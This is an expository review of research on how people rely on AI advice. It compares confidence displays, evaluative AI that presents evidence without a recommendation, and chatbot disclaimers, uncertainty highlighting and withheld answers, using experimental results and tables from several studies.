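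Even a well-calibrated confidence score can fail to show which advice is more likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI is right about 80 of 100 loan applications and displays 80% every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but the loan officer sees the same score on the 20 wrong recommendations as on the 80 right ones. Another AI has the same overall accuracy but displays 95% for half of the applications and 65% for the rest, and is right that often in each half. It is also well calibrated, and the officer can see which recommendations are riskier. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls this property metacognitive sensitivity, meaning that confidence tends to be high when the AI is right and low when it is wrong.

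Whether the officer benefits from it depends on how well they decide the 50 doubtful applications. If they follow the AI on the other 50 and get 75% of the doubtful ones right on their own, the number of correct decisions rises from 80 to 85. If they get only 60% of the doubtful ones right, the number falls to 77 or 78, which is worse than following the AI on all 100.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, ran into this problem. In their first experiment, 72 people used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They made their own prediction first, then chose between it and the AI's. The researchers told some of them that the AI's prediction was correct "N times out of 10" for similar people, where N varied by case. They had checked that these numbers were well calibrated.

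People who saw the AI's confidence levels adjusted their reliance sensibly, choosing its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%. People who didn't see them chose the prediction about equally often at every level (p < .001 for the difference in pattern). The adjustment also occurred when relying on the AI meant handing over the decision without seeing its prediction.

Yet the final decisions were no more accurate. Participants alone were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI. When the AI was confident, they usually agreed with it already, so following it more often changed few answers. When it was unsure, the cases were hard for people too, and their own predictions were no better than the AI's. Zhang and colleagues also told half of the participants that they knew one thing the AI didn't, which was whether the person was married. This made no significant difference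 to accuracy, perhaps because one extra fact gave them too small an advantage.

A second experiment replaced the confidence numbers with feature attributions. These did not help people adjust their reliance, but only nine people saw them, so the result is weak evidence about feature attributions in general.

Newer research on confidence gives similar results. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which tentative wording made people less confident and less willing to accept AI answers, but no more accurate. It also cites Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that an AI's stated confidence affects whether people believe it is correct, but the accuracy they have observed has more effect on whether they accept its advice. An officer who has seen several confident recommendations turn out wrong may reasonably start to ignore the AI's stated confidence.

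### Giving evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that the recommendation itself is the problem. He imagines two friends who help with hard decisions. Bluster always gives an answer and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives evidence for and against it. Only three people in an audience of more than 100 preferred Bluster, yet most explainable AI behaves like Bluster. Miller thinks cognitive forcing changes little, because the system still gives a recommendation, only later.

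His alternative, evaluative AI, helps people test their own ideas. In one example, a doctor examines a skin lesion with seven possible diagnoses. The system highlights the three most likely without choosing between them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, it shows that the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it. The doctor can then check another diagnosis the same way.

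Miller bases this on research into how experts decide. They tend to use intuition to pick a few plausible options and then look for evidence about each. In one study he cites, trainee anaesthetists who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. Those who did best quickly formed an idea and then looked for evidence against it. A system that presents only the case for its own recommendation gives people little help in finding evidence against it.

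Miller recommends evaluative AI for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to consider. He accepts that it will probably take more effort to use than a recommendation, and that people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence.

#### Three experiments on evaluative AI

In the first test, Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether houses in Ames, Iowa, had a low, medium or high price. They measured how strongly each feature supported an option with a weight of evidence:

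Weight = log [P(feature | option) / P(feature | any other option)]

Suppose 40% of borrowers who default had missed earlier payments, compared with 10% of those who repay. Missed payments are four times as common among defaulters, so their weight in favour of default is the natural log of 4, or about 1.4. A feature that is equally common in both groups has a weight of zero.

One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without being told which price it referred to. The evaluative AI group saw the evidence for and against all three prices, with no recommendation. The AI was wrong on six of the 12 houses.

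| What people saw | Agreed with AI when it was right | Agreed with AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 82.2% | 73.9% |
| Evidence for an unnamed option | 58.8% | 54.2% |
| Evidence on every option | 75.6% | 53.3% |

Evaluative AI reduced agreement with wrong answers by about 21 percentage points, but it also reduced agreement with right ones by about 7 points. People also gave more accurate probabilities for the three prices and took no longer overall. But even if everyone who disagreed with a wrong answer had found the right one, people would have done better with the recommendation if the AI was right more than about 76% of the time.

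Evidence can mislead people just as a recommendation can. In a follow-up with 95 people, everyone in the evaluative AI group misjudged one expensive house as medium-priced because the evidence supported that answer.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit. In his preregistered experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income. He scored the estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

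| What people saw | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| AI's estimate only | 0.173 |
| Evidence for and against, shown at once | 0.185 |
| No AI | 0.200 |
| AI's estimate and evidence | 0.201 |
| Evidence for and against, on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 |

The differences between groups were not significant after a correction for multiple tests (p = .154). But the evaluative AI group did worst, and a rough calculation from the averages and spreads suggests that chance would seldom produce a gap as large as the one between it and the best group (p of about .02, allowing for the ten possible pairs). Evaluative AI may therefore have done harm as well as failing to help.

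Only 63% of the evaluative AI group opened all the evidence for every case, even though they could earn a £6 bonus. When Kornowicz asked participants how they had decided, 92% of those without AI mentioned at least one of the person's characteristics, compared with 55% of the evaluative AI group. The evidence does not seem to have made people think harder about the case.

The third experiment, from *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), used word puzzles. The 290 participants looked at 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither people's accuracy nor their ability to tell real themes from false ones differed significantly between the designs. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation.

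Recommendations did lower the amount of evidence people required before saying that a theme was present, most of all when an explanation came with them. People using evaluative AI required about as much evidence as people without AI. Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias. It would be dangerous when an investigator is deciding whether someone is a suspect. In this task, however, people without AI appear to have leaned strongly towards saying that no theme was present, so the lower threshold may have brought people who received recommendations closer to neutral.

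#### Softer forms of advice

Designers can also have the AI give its assessment without recommending an action. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, participants read summaries of eight mental health emergencies and chose whether to send medical help or the police. Recommendations from a biased AI led both clinicians and non-experts to send the police more often to Black or Muslim men. When the AI gave a descriptive flag instead, their decisions were as unbiased as those made without AI. This is good evidence that wording affects how much bad advice sways people, but a flag might also make good advice less influential.

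Kornowicz mentions two other approaches. Cresswell and colleagues helped people identify images more accurately by showing them a short list of likely answers. Ma and colleagues reduced overreliance by showing a recommendation only when the AI was more likely than the person to be right about that case. Their approach requires a good estimate of what each person knows.

### Warnings, highlights and hidden answers in chatbots

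*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three changes to a language model's advice. One added a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". Another highlighted words in red or pink if the model had given them a low probability. The third left out the final answer, so people had to work it out from the model's argument.

Their preregistered experiment had 400 participants. Each answered two difficult questions from the law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. The advice on the law-school questions was right half the time. The next table covers only cases where a participant's first answer to a law-school question differed from the advice.

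| Advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With final answer left out | 58% | 37% |

All three changes reduced overreliance in at least some analyses, but final accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy with ordinary advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved Bo and colleagues' measure of appropriate reliance (the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice), which rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = .04).

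That result needs replication. It was the only significant improvement among the 12 comparisons of this ratio, it comes from just two questions, and the disclaimer did not produce a significant improvement for the jars. The researchers also warn that people may stop noticing a message that appears every time.

The jar results show more clearly how a design can discourage people from using advice, whether or not it is helpful. When the model left out its final calculation, the share of people who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%. These participants also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first answer. Highlighting uncertain words made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful, and feel less confident. The highlights marked words that were hard for the model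 to predict, which are not necessarily the words where its argument went wrong.

People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had used the advice well. On the law-school questions, confidence rose more when people wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they chose correctly (p = .02). The disclaimer again did better. With it, people who followed wrong advice gained less confidence than people who followed right advice (p = .04).

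Other evidence suggests that simple warnings can help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments with 616 people in total, most of whom classified tissue samples with an AI's help and then without it. People acquired less of the AI's bias when they were warned. That could matter for a loan officer who learns the job alongside an AI and later has to work without it.

For some uses of chatbots, it is harder to tell whether less reliance is an improvement. The title of *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports less reliance, but a draft letter, for example, usually has no single right version that would show whether the change helped.

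### Better judgement or just less agreement?

One way to compare the designs is by the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

| Design | Gap with ordinary design | Gap with new design |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing designs (Buçinca and colleagues) | 8 points | 19 points |
| Evaluative AI (Le and colleagues) | 8 points | 22 points |
| Disclaimer (Bo and colleagues) | 10 points | 27 points |
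| Highlighted words (Bo and colleagues) | 10 points | 14 points |
| Answer left out (Bo and colleagues) | 10 points | 21 points |

The gap widened in every case, which looks like better judgement, but in the meal and house-price experiments it could also have widened because people ignored the AI. People deciding alone can match right recommendations much more often than wrong ones.

Based on a rough check against the group without AI, the forcing designs seem to have improved people's judgement somewhat. If forcing had only made people ignore some of the advice at random and choose an ingredient as they would have without AI, they would have had to do this a little under half the time to get 27% of the meals right where the AI was wrong. They would then have been right on about 57% of the meals where the AI was right, but the actual figure was about 67%. Each of these averages could be off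 by several points.

Le and colleagues had no group without AI, so we can't make the same check for their experiment. Kornowicz did have such a group, and it scored slightly better than the people who used evaluative AI. With accuracy unchanged in the word puzzles, only one of the three experiments supports evaluative AI.

Bo and colleagues counted only cases where people disagreed with the advice at first. If participants had ignored a third of that advice at random, both rates would have fallen by a third and their ratio would have stayed the same. On the law-school questions, the ratio rose with all three changes, but only the increase from the disclaimer was significant. There was no consistent improvement for the jars. The evidence for links to sources is stronger, because they helped with both right and wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

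Confidence displays are different because they give people new information about which advice is likely to be wrong. A bank could use them to send applications to a more experienced officer when the AI's confidence is low, but in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, each participant had to decide all of their cases themselves.
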